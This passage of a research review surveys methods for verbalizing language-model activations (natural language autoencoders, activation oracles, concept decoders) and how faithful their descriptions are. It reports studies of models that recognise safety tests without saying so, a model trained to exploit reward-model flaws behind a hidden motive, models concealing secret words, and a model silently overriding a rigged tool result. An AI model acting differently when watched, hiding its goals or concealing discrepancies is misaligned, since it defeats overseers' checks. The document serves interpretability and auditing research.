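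This persistence suggested that the model had learned to look for signs of a user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which is good independent support for the hypothesis but doesn't confirm every detail of the descriptions.

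It is less clear how much the NLA contributed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described to Claude Opus only the behaviour in this and three other published NLA case studies, and Opus could guess each cause. The NLA may still have saved time by drawing attention to the right guess, but these cases do not show that it found causes that ordinary reasoning would have missed.

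### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. Researchers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of this, but a model might represent that it is being tested without saying so in that reasoning. To look for this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions of its activations at 50 random tokens of each response. They counted a response as "aware" if a grader model found a clear reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

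Nobody can directly observe whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked the measure by making three changes that should raise or lower its value if it works.

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary conversations. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the measure flagged 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16 per cent of responses in a test of destructive actions, but under 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai. In the destructive-action test, the model never mentioned being tested.
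- **Steering.** They added or subtracted a direction obtained by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a similar prompt that did not. Adding it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

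The low rate on real conversations is important because the rule flags a response if just one of its 50 descriptions refers to testing. A false alarm in one description per thousand would therefore flag about 5 per cent of responses. But the comparison with real use and the realism edits both change the text, so a verbalizer that inferred from the subject matter that a passage came from a test could produce the same pattern. Steering provides better evidence, particularly when researchers subtract the direction. If references to testing then become rarer, those references probably depended on something in the activations. But steering also changes the model's responses, so this check doesn't fully rule out inference from the text.

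The measure is useful for comparing conditions, but its percentages don't estimate how often the model is aware of a test. In a blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the measure flagged, apparently because the 50 random tokens usually missed the short passage where the model mentioned its suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing game with a known answer. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI responses, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find the common motive behind the model's odd habits. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools. An NLA at a later layer described individual habits but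 not the motive.

### Activation oracles learn to answer questions

An NLA's verbalizer selects what to mention, whereas an activation oracle receives activations and a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and is trained to answer correctly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations. The correct answers came from the text and its labels, so this training rewards the use of any information that helps answer the questions, whether or not the target model uses that information.

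The oracles could also answer questions unlike their training examples. One test used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Prompts tried to elicit the word directly, the models did not reveal it, and the oracle had to name it from their activations. It succeeded 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks.

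A question can also suggest a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles, simple rewording of the questions changed the oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. More NLA training beforehand didn't reliably produce better oracles, and training a model to reproduce the preceding text instead was competitive and took less compute.

An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader could. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by splitting a model's written reasoning in two. They asked questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.24 to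 0.44. Their oracles still often gave false answers. Repeated sampling helped on the secret-word task, where a single answer was right 47 per cent of the time. In the fifth of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 94 per cent of the time.

### Predictive concept decoders learn to predict text

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, put a narrow channel between the activations and the model that answers questions. An encoder with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts keeps only the 16 strongest at each token. A decoder receives these concepts without the original activations. The first stage of training splits web text into short segments. The encoder reads the target's activations on one segment, and the decoder must predict the next by minimising

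−Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, E(a))

where the s's are the tokens of the next segment and E(a) is the list of concepts. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different ones.

A reader can look up the concepts behind an answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned dates or times about 30 per cent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in more than 90 per cent of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected these errors by suppressing neurons related to dates, which is independent causal evidence that such concepts contribute to the errors.

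The narrow channel can lose important information. In one test, users tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to recognise from the prompt what Llama was about to do. It succeeded half the time when the request was disguised as a dream, while every other method scored below 30 per cent. But for another disguise, removing the channel more than tripled the decoder's success rate. More training data helped at first, but the quality of the concepts levelled off at around 100 million tokens.

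### Maximally-activating example metamodels write matching text

A description needs someone or something to judge it, and an NLA's judge is a reconstructor that is itself a trained model. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, published in November, let the target do the judging. Their maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM) receives a direction v and writes a passage x that should produce the same direction in the target. Its score is

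s(v, x) = maxₜ cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the target's activation at token t of the passage. Anyone can check the score by running the target once on the passage.

The MAEM's output is an example, so the reader has to work out what it has in common with the original. For a sentence about letters that stopped coming after a telegram, the MAEM produced a passage about a man who never came back from the war, although the original did not mention war. On activations from ordinary text in Qwen3.6-27B, a single MAEM passage reached an average cosine of 0.80, after subtracting what all activations have in common. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of text reached 0.60, and feeding the target an NLA's descriptions gave 0.64 to 0.74. The NLA's descriptions were not written to be fed to the target, so it is fairer to compare how well a reader can interpret each method's output.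 Given eight outputs and ten possible concepts, a judge model identified the concept behind a steering vector 96 per cent of the time with the MAEM and 93 per cent with the NLA, a difference that could be due to chance. But when a question depended on an unstated intermediate fact, the NLA named that fact in 82 per cent of cases and the MAEM in 50 per cent.

A high cosine means that the passage produces a similar activation, but it doesn't show which property of the passage is responsible. The passages also tend to resemble one another. Feature descriptions based on them matched only 38 per cent of the other texts that activated an SAE feature, compared with 71 per cent for descriptions based on real text. For 6.5 per cent of features, none of 64 attempts activated the feature.

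### Does the training target track the activation or its use?

| Method | Output | What training rewards | What the target tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA | A description | Rebuilding the activation | The activation |
| MAEM | An example text | Producing the same direction in the target | The activation |
| Activation oracle | An answer | Correct answers to set questions | An outside reader's use |
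| Predictive concept decoder | Concepts and an answer | Predicting the text that follows, then answering questions | Use for prediction and by an outside reader |

In the earlier example with two coordinates, an NLA or a MAEM would get most of its reward for conveying h₁, which varies a lot but has no effect on later layers. A predictive concept decoder would keep h₂, which later layers use, if h₂ helped predict what follows. An oracle would learn whichever coordinate its questions were about.

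Even the decoder does not directly learn what the target's later layers use, because it is trained to predict web text written mostly by people. Huang and colleagues also trained it to match the target's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse. In a related setting, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that matching a model's output probabilities reproduced its changed behaviour better than matching its activations.

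Bazzani and Mossing's training curves show that descriptions can improve on one kind of target while getting worse on the other. Results on every test improved dramatically in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or which technique the model might have used to solve a mathematics problem. Descriptions may lose information that helps an auditor as they gain information that helps the reconstructor more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as NLA descriptions become more useful for predicting behaviour, they also gain more unsupported details.

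Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether tools for interpreting activations help predict if editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Opus did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE than with the conversation alone, for either of the two target models. The study did not include predictive concept decoders or MAEMs.

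The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions identified that part of the prompt as the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases. The activations may not contain that relationship, or the tools may fail to describe it. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither further training nor any of their changes to the NLA improved the result, and they suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

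## Does a text that rebuilds an activation describe it correctly?

Because an NLA's training rewards reconstruction and not truth, a false description can score well if it leads the reconstructor to the right vector.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that reconstruction requires a text to identify an activation, not to explain what it does. They imagine a description claiming that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, deleting the second leaves the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, affects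 the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstruction.

Two true descriptions can also differ in what they explain. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first suggests how a model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from each phrase, both would get the same score. A better test of an explanation is to replace Texas with California in the model's activations and see whether it answers "Sacramento", because this checks a prediction about what the network will do.

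The argument is about what a good score guarantees. NLA descriptions could still be mostly true if true words usually bring the reconstruction closer to the activation, so we have to measure how serious the problem is.

### Two readings of the steering experiments

The edit from "reward" to "penalty" led Opus 4.6 to give more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the description had captured a belief the model used to choose a number.

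Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The difference between the two reconstructions carries the content of the edit, so adding it to the activation may work much like adding "even numbers are penalised" to the prompt. The experiment would then show only that something at that token affects the choice. It could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the same change. They raise a similar doubt about test awareness, because an activation that reflected only how artificial a prompt looks would rise and fall under the same changes as a belief that the prompt is a test.

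The weak reading accounts for all the results, so the experiments do not establish the strong one.

Šekrst and Geld suggest using the same technique to check single clauses. A researcher edits only the clause about what the activation does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support that clause, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares the result with what the clause predicts.

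### How many of the claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the accuracy of claims about the text the target had read, which a judge model can check. Claims about a passage's theme, such as Korean dynastic records, were true more often than claims about names or quotations. False claims were usually close to the subject. For one passage on Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore trust repeated themes more than isolated details.

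They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were too noisy for the reconstructor to be a reliable test of any single claim. Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness alone would produce this order, since a false claim about the right subject still helps locate the activation. None of the deleted claims concerned what the model was doing with the text.

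In Anthropic's Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although training might be expected to remove false claims if true ones help reconstruction more. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as FVE rose. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, they found that 76 to 93 per cent of claims, depending on the model, were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In an example from Qwen, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different invented names.

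But a judge model that was given only the descriptions from the released NLAs picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. So a description can be very informative as a whole even when most of its individual claims are wrong, which is how descriptions can become more informative during training without becoming more accurate.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that tests the argument more directly. They warm-started one NLA on deliberately implausible summaries and another in the usual way. After training, the first reached an FVE of 0.68 and the second 0.70. A judge model rated 0.7 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent of the second's. Implausible claims therefore barely reduced the quality of reconstruction.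 Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of the second NLA's claims that were rated plausible, from 21 per cent after its warm start to 7.6 per cent.

### Can descriptions separate true claims from false ones?

Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations better than the trained decoder did.

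Denamganaï, writing in October 2026, calls this ability identification and contrasts it with discrimination, the ability to tell a true description of an activation from a false one. The study used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and activations from 40 conversations. To score a candidate description c of an activation h, it fed c to the NLA's own reconstructor and calculated

cos(reconstruction from c, h)

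This test favours the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer, and because the score uses the real activation, which a human reader would not have.

The identification test compared the NLA's description of each activation with its descriptions of eight other activations, and the activation's own description won all 320 comparisons. For the discrimination test, another language model rewrote the description to change one claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons (95 per cent confidence interval 47 to 73 per cent), against 50 per cent expected by chance.

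The geometry explains why a false word costs so little. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by 22 degrees. Changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore about

arccos(cos 22° × cos 1.6°) ≈ 22.06°

Denamganaï also measured an increase in error of 0.06 degrees when a single claim was changed. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so a true description in new words scored worse than a false one in nearly the same words.

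However, Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that 93 per cent of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model lacked support in the text or contradicted it, so in many pairs both versions may have been false. The score could not pick out a true claim in those pairs, so the 60 per cent figure may understate how well it separates true claims from false ones. The comparison also covers only claims about the conversation.

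### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, published in July, measures how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. The reconstruction score is

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that do not belong together. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changes a single claim to a false alternative, rebuilds the activation and calculates the drop:

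Δr = r(original description) − r(description with the claim flipped)

Dingeto calls the claim "grounded" if the drop exceeds a threshold. The reconstruction depends on a grounded claim, but the claim may be false, so the term can be misleading.

The edits must change nothing else. Dingeto's first editing model often rewrote the surrounding text too, and only 68 per cent of its edits were valid. The extra changes made about seven times as many claims appear grounded. A second model produced valid edits 99 per cent of the time.

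Dingeto applied the test to 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, but only 2.1 per cent of the claims counted as grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised this to 4.2 per cent. Both figures are lower bounds because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

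The score seems to depend on the general meaning of the whole description. Paraphrasing the description preserved 89 per cent of the score, while masking its content words left 4 per cent. A linear probe could recover only about 6 per cent of the specific facts from the activation, after correcting for chance. The verbalizer may therefore have added details that the activation did not contain, at least in a form that simple methods can read.

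### Have the two halves invented a code?

False words could also carry real information. If the verbalizer and reconstructor came to use "market" to mean "forest", the description would mislead a person, but the reconstructor would still rebuild the activation just as well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with training, so they found little evidence of a code. Rewriting descriptions to make them coherent, or shortening them to a few sentences, reduced FVE more, but those changes also remove information.

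Denamganaï reached a similar result with a different measure: how far an edit to a description moves the reconstruction, as a percentage of how far substituting another activation's description would move it. The median paraphrase by an outside model scored only 2.1 per cent. Shuffling all the words scored 15.2 per cent, so the reconstructor relies somewhat on word order. About one paraphrase in 20 scored above 25 per cent, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them.

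In small artificial experiments, however, Dingeto found codes in all five runs of standard NLA training. The target model processed template stories. Each gave a name, a place and an object before the token where Dingeto took the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her in a market with a mirror and predicted that she would paint, yet the description scored 0.94. Flipping "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while flipping the correct name lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor relied on "paint" even though the activation could not have contained the activity, which the model had not yet reached.

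To test whether these words were a private convention, Dingeto trained a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's descriptions. In the coded parts of the descriptions, 53 to 89 per cent of claims were grounded with the original reconstructor, compared with 8 to 23 per cent with the independent one. True claims stayed grounded, whereas they would have lost their effect too if the second reconstructor had simply been worse.

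These results show that training for reconstruction can produce a code even when nobody rewards secrecy, and that a comparison with an independent reconstructor can detect it. They do not contradict the paraphrase tests, which used NLAs built from large language models. Dingeto's tests on the Qwen NLA also suggested that its score came from ordinary meaning.

### Is the verbalizer only guessing the nearby text?

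Like an activation oracle, an NLA's verbalizer may guess the nearby text from the activation and then write what any reader would infer from that text, which critics call text inversion. The resulting description might be accurate, but it would give an auditor no information beyond what is in the transcript.

NLAs restate their input to some extent, and their descriptions sometimes quote it word for word. Denamganaï reports that Audrey Anurin found that the released NLAs largely summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions from another model's verbalizer, with a loss equal to 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Millicent Li and colleagues showed that the input text alone was enough to solve existing benchmarks for methods that describe activations in words.

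Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their descriptions cannot copy long inputs in full, because the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. Dingeto also gave the reconstructor the original text instead of the description, and the score fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The reconstructor had trained on descriptions, so unfamiliar formatting explains part of the drop, though Dingeto thinks it doesn't explain most of it. The comparison rules out plain copying, but a good summary of the text could still explain the score of 0.84.

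A stronger test uses information that is absent from the input text. Activation oracles passed such a test by naming secret words that the target model had learned in training. The NLA that helped to uncover Haiku 3.5's hidden motive is less clear evidence. Both of its halves started as copies of that model, so the verbalizer may have inherited information about the motive instead of getting it from the activation.

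Denamganaï proposes a cleaner experiment that steers the target into two different internal states while it processes the same transcript. Anyone who reads only the transcript can't tell the states apart better than chance, so a verbalizer that can must be using the activation.

### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto tried rewarding verbalizers for grounded claims, but they merely restructured their sentences to score better. The remedy Dingeto proposes, called RECAP, trains the target model instead. Small linear classifiers read the target's activations during its training and predict chosen content, such as which of 64 words appeared recently. The target minimises

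language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

so it learns to keep that content in a form that a linear probe can read. The weight w sets how much this matters.

In the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on RECAP models described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The benefit was smaller in Pythia-160M, a real language model. The new verbalizer's claims that one of the chosen words had appeared were right about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without RECAP.

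Probes trained afterwards were much more reliable than the verbalizer. They ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent without RECAP. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that replaced a true word with whichever false word lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87 per cent of the usual penalty for a false word. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95 per cent of the time, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

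The protection covers only the content that researchers choose in advance. It mostly disappears within a few hundred steps if training continues without the classifiers, and adding it to a finished model requires further training. It guarantees that the activation stores the chosen content, but not that the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held this content, the model's behaviour barely changed.

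### Flow-NLA rewards likelihood

Lek and colleagues proposed a different repair in September 2026. For activations scaled to length 1, the lowest average squared error that any reconstructor can achieve from a text z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that the verbalizer would describe with z. A text that rules out possibilities without changing the length of this average earns nothing for doing so.

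Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The word "horizontal" rules out the last two. But the remaining pair averages to zero, as all four do, so the lowest error is 2 with or without the word.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and the reconstructor has to estimate it. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy lies midway between the directions of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The copy alone cannot settle which is right, but the word "horizontal" rules out (0, 1). The verbalizer's reward is

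R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

where ε̂ is the estimated noise and λ = log(a²/b²) runs from −8, which is nearly all noise, to 8, which is nearly all signal. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the text, R approximates a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the activation given the text. In the example, "horizontal" earns about log 2, or 0.69 nats, for halving the number of possibilities.

The table compares Flow-NLAs with standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same models. Classification accuracy measures how well a judge could identify properties of the source text from the description.

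| Target model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

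Flow-NLA reduced false claims in all three models with little change in classification accuracy, but most claims were still unsupported. Its descriptions were slightly worse than the standard ones for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification, and slightly better for Gemma. The theory explains why the new reward captures more information but not why the descriptions should contain fewer false claims, so that improvement is an empirical finding that depends on automated judges. A likelihood reward still rewards descriptions for identifying the activation, so Šekrst and Geld's objection applies to it too.

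### Preference training with a separate reader

Another method from September 2026 uses text inversion deliberately. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to reconstruct a passage of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. For each activation, they then sampled eight reconstructions and scored them with

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

To calculate G and D, a separate, frozen model reads only the reconstruction and answers one question about the passage's gist and one about a detail. This model never trains with the verbalizer, so the two cannot develop a shared code. A judge compares the answers with the original passage. The score A measures how well the names and numbers in the two texts match.

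The scores provide pairs of a better text z⁺ and a worse text z⁻. Training then minimises the direct preference optimisation loss

−log σ( β [ log(π(z⁺)/π₀(z⁺)) − log(π(z⁻)/π₀(z⁻)) ] )

where π is the probability that the verbalizer gives a text, π₀ is that probability before the current round of training, σ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the verbalizer may move. The loss falls as the better text becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

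A small Qwen model reading activations from Llama-3.1-8B improved its combined score for gist and detail from 0.39 to 0.62 over four rounds. The best competing method scored 0.49, though the comparison did not include NLAs. Training only on the better texts hardly helped, so the gain depended on contrasting them with worse ones. But Qwen3-32B answered and judged the questions in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases. The share of outputs consisting largely of repeated phrases also rose, from 1.5 to 37 per cent.

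On summaries of patient notes, where Llama read its own activations, the method invented a patient's name in 10 per cent of cases, compared with 87 to 99 per cent for verbalizers trained to answer questions. The rate was 6 per cent before preference training, so that training doesn't explain the low figure. The model usually left the name out, and gave the correct one only 3 per cent of the time. Preference training reduced its accuracy on the patient's sex from 96 to 70 per cent, the same accuracy the judge achieved without any text.

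Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement with the source text. A perfect version of their method would return the prompt, which an auditor usually already has, and would not reveal what the model was doing with it.

### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means, because they don't regard a good reconstruction as proof that a description is true. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a code tool that was rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features influence an answer. The graph showed that the model used both numbers but attended more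 strongly to the one it had calculated itself.

The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. The graph supported their account of where the number came from but did not test this interpretation.

Šekrst and Geld agree that descriptions should be checked, but think this is hardest in the cases that matter most. Researchers can test a claim about a rhyme or a sum by steering or by tracing features, but for a suspected hidden goal in a deployed model, they may have no independent record of what the model was trying to do. Šekrst and Geld would therefore list claims about purpose separately, as hypotheses, until they pass an intervention test. They would also publish the error rate for claims that can be checked against the text, and treat it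 as the lowest reasonable estimate for claims that cannot. For Anthropic's open-model NLAs, that would mean assuming at least three in four untested claims about the model's reasoning are wrong.

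## Which assumptions about who uses the summary can fail?

A summary that contains no false claims can still mislead someone who uses it for a purpose its makers did not intend. Whether it is safe to use depends on the user, the inputs and the network, any of which can change after researchers test it.

In the 16-state example, the consumer checks whether a + b is at least 4. Each summary in the table makes no errors at first, but a single small change is enough to introduce errors.

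| What changes | Summary | Errors before | Errors after | A summary that still makes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold rises from 4 to 5 | The yes/no class | 0% | 18.75% | The sum |
| Test inputs all had a = b, but now all 16 pairs occur | "Is a at least 2?" | 0% | 25% | The yes/no class |
| Someone adds 1 to a | The yes/no class | 0% | 25% | The sum |

### The decision stays the same

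With the threshold at 5, only three of the 16 pairs should get a "yes". The old "no" label is still reliable, but the old "yes" label covers three pairs with a sum of 4 and three with a larger sum, so the best guess is wrong for three of the 16 pairs. Someone without the summary could do equally well by always answering "no".

The old label still provides 0.32 of the 0.70 bits that the new decision requires, but whether those bits improve the decision depends on the loss assigned to each kind of error. Suppose a missed "yes" has a loss of 3 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. Without a summary, the best policy is always to answer "no", which gives an average loss of 9/16. Answering "yes" whenever the old label is "yes" reduces the average loss to 3/16.

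The later layers of a frozen network cannot change their decision like this, but people often use an old summary to answer new questions. Adapting summaries to one question can make them less useful for another. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA extra training on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, with a bonus for naming the word. They then tested it on models with other secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions named the word more often, by 26 percentage points on average, but mentioned signs of concealment, such as "hint" or "secret", less often, by 9 points. This helps an auditor who wants to know the word, but not one who wants to know whether the model is hiding anything. For Gemma-3-12B, both rates rose, by 4 and 9 points respectively, so the trade-off is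 not inevitable.

One repair is to list the likely decisions in advance and keep the distinctions that any of them depends on. For thresholds of 4 and 5, three classes are enough (sums of 0–3, 4, and 5–6), which take 1.33 bits. Keeping the sum itself serves every threshold but takes 2.66 bits. By Blackwell's theorem, no real compression can serve every conceivable decision, so storing the original activations where possible is also sensible, because they can then be summarised again when the question changes.

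### The inputs stay the same

If a equals b in every test input, the sum is 2a, so the label "is a at least 2?" always gives the right decision. But among all 16 pairs, it is wrong for (1,3), (2,0), (2,1) and (3,0).

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues warn that methods such as DAS may find a variable that exists only on the narrow set of inputs used to find it. They compare this with a child who sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs match or neither does. If the child succeeds at this but fails when up and down arrows replace the faces, the child's internal state represents, at best, sameness within some limited domain.

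Testing on ordinary prompts can also miss most of the effect of fine-tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the secret-word game moved a model's activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the game as on neutral prompts. For Llama-3.3-70B, the original NLA's FVE fell by 0.08 on neutral prompts and by 0.31 on prompts about the game, so testing only neutral prompts would have made the NLA look far more reliable than it was on game prompts.

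Some summaries do remain faithful on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), which located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as a price check in Turkish lira. Researchers can test a summary on deliberately varied inputs, especially inputs where coincidental patterns in the original data no longer hold, and claim faithfulness only for the range tested.

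### Nobody alters the state

Adding 1 to a raises a sum of 2 to 3, which is still a "no", but raises a sum of 3 to 4, which is a "yes". Both had the label "no", so the label can't predict the effect of the edit. For a summary to survive an edit e, any two activations h and h′ with the same label must also satisfy

g(e(h)) = g(e(h′))

where g is the consumer's function. The sum meets this condition when e adds 1 to a. It fails when e overwrites a with 1. That edit turns (0,3) into (1,3), a "yes", and (3,0) into (1,0), a "no", although both pairs began with a sum of 3. Interchange interventions overwrite part of an activation in just this way, so a summary that is safe for one kind of edit can be unsafe for another.

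If researchers know which edits to expect, they can treat those edits as inputs in the class-splitting procedure for bisimulation. Allowing for a single edit that adds 1 to *a* gives three classes, with sums of 0–2, 3 and 4–6. Identifying the class then takes 1.56 bits instead of 0.95.

In language models, the usual edit is steering. Because the effect of an SAE feature depends heavily on its context, its label rarely determines what steering with it will do. The wording of written descriptions follows some edits quite well. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used analogies to build activations that no single input had produced. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and gave the result to an NLA's verbalizer. Across about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions named the fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time,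 depending on the model, and almost never named the subtracted word. When the third word's activation alone never led the verbalizer to name the fourth word, the combination still did so 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that the verbalizer responds sensibly to simple arithmetic on activations. But the study did not run the later layers on the combined vectors, so it provides no evidence that the target model would treat one of them as "queen". Testing this would require putting the vector into the network and observing the result.

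### The reader can extract the information

Mutual information counts everything that a reader with unlimited knowledge and computing power could infer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them.

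Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of prediction methods that a particular reader can use. Each method f takes an observation x, or no observation (written ∅), and gives a probability distribution over the unknown y. The reader must always be free to ignore x. The reader's uncertainty after seeing X is the lowest average log loss that any method in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log f[x](y)], over all f in V

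The V-information is the reduction in uncertainty that X makes possible:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

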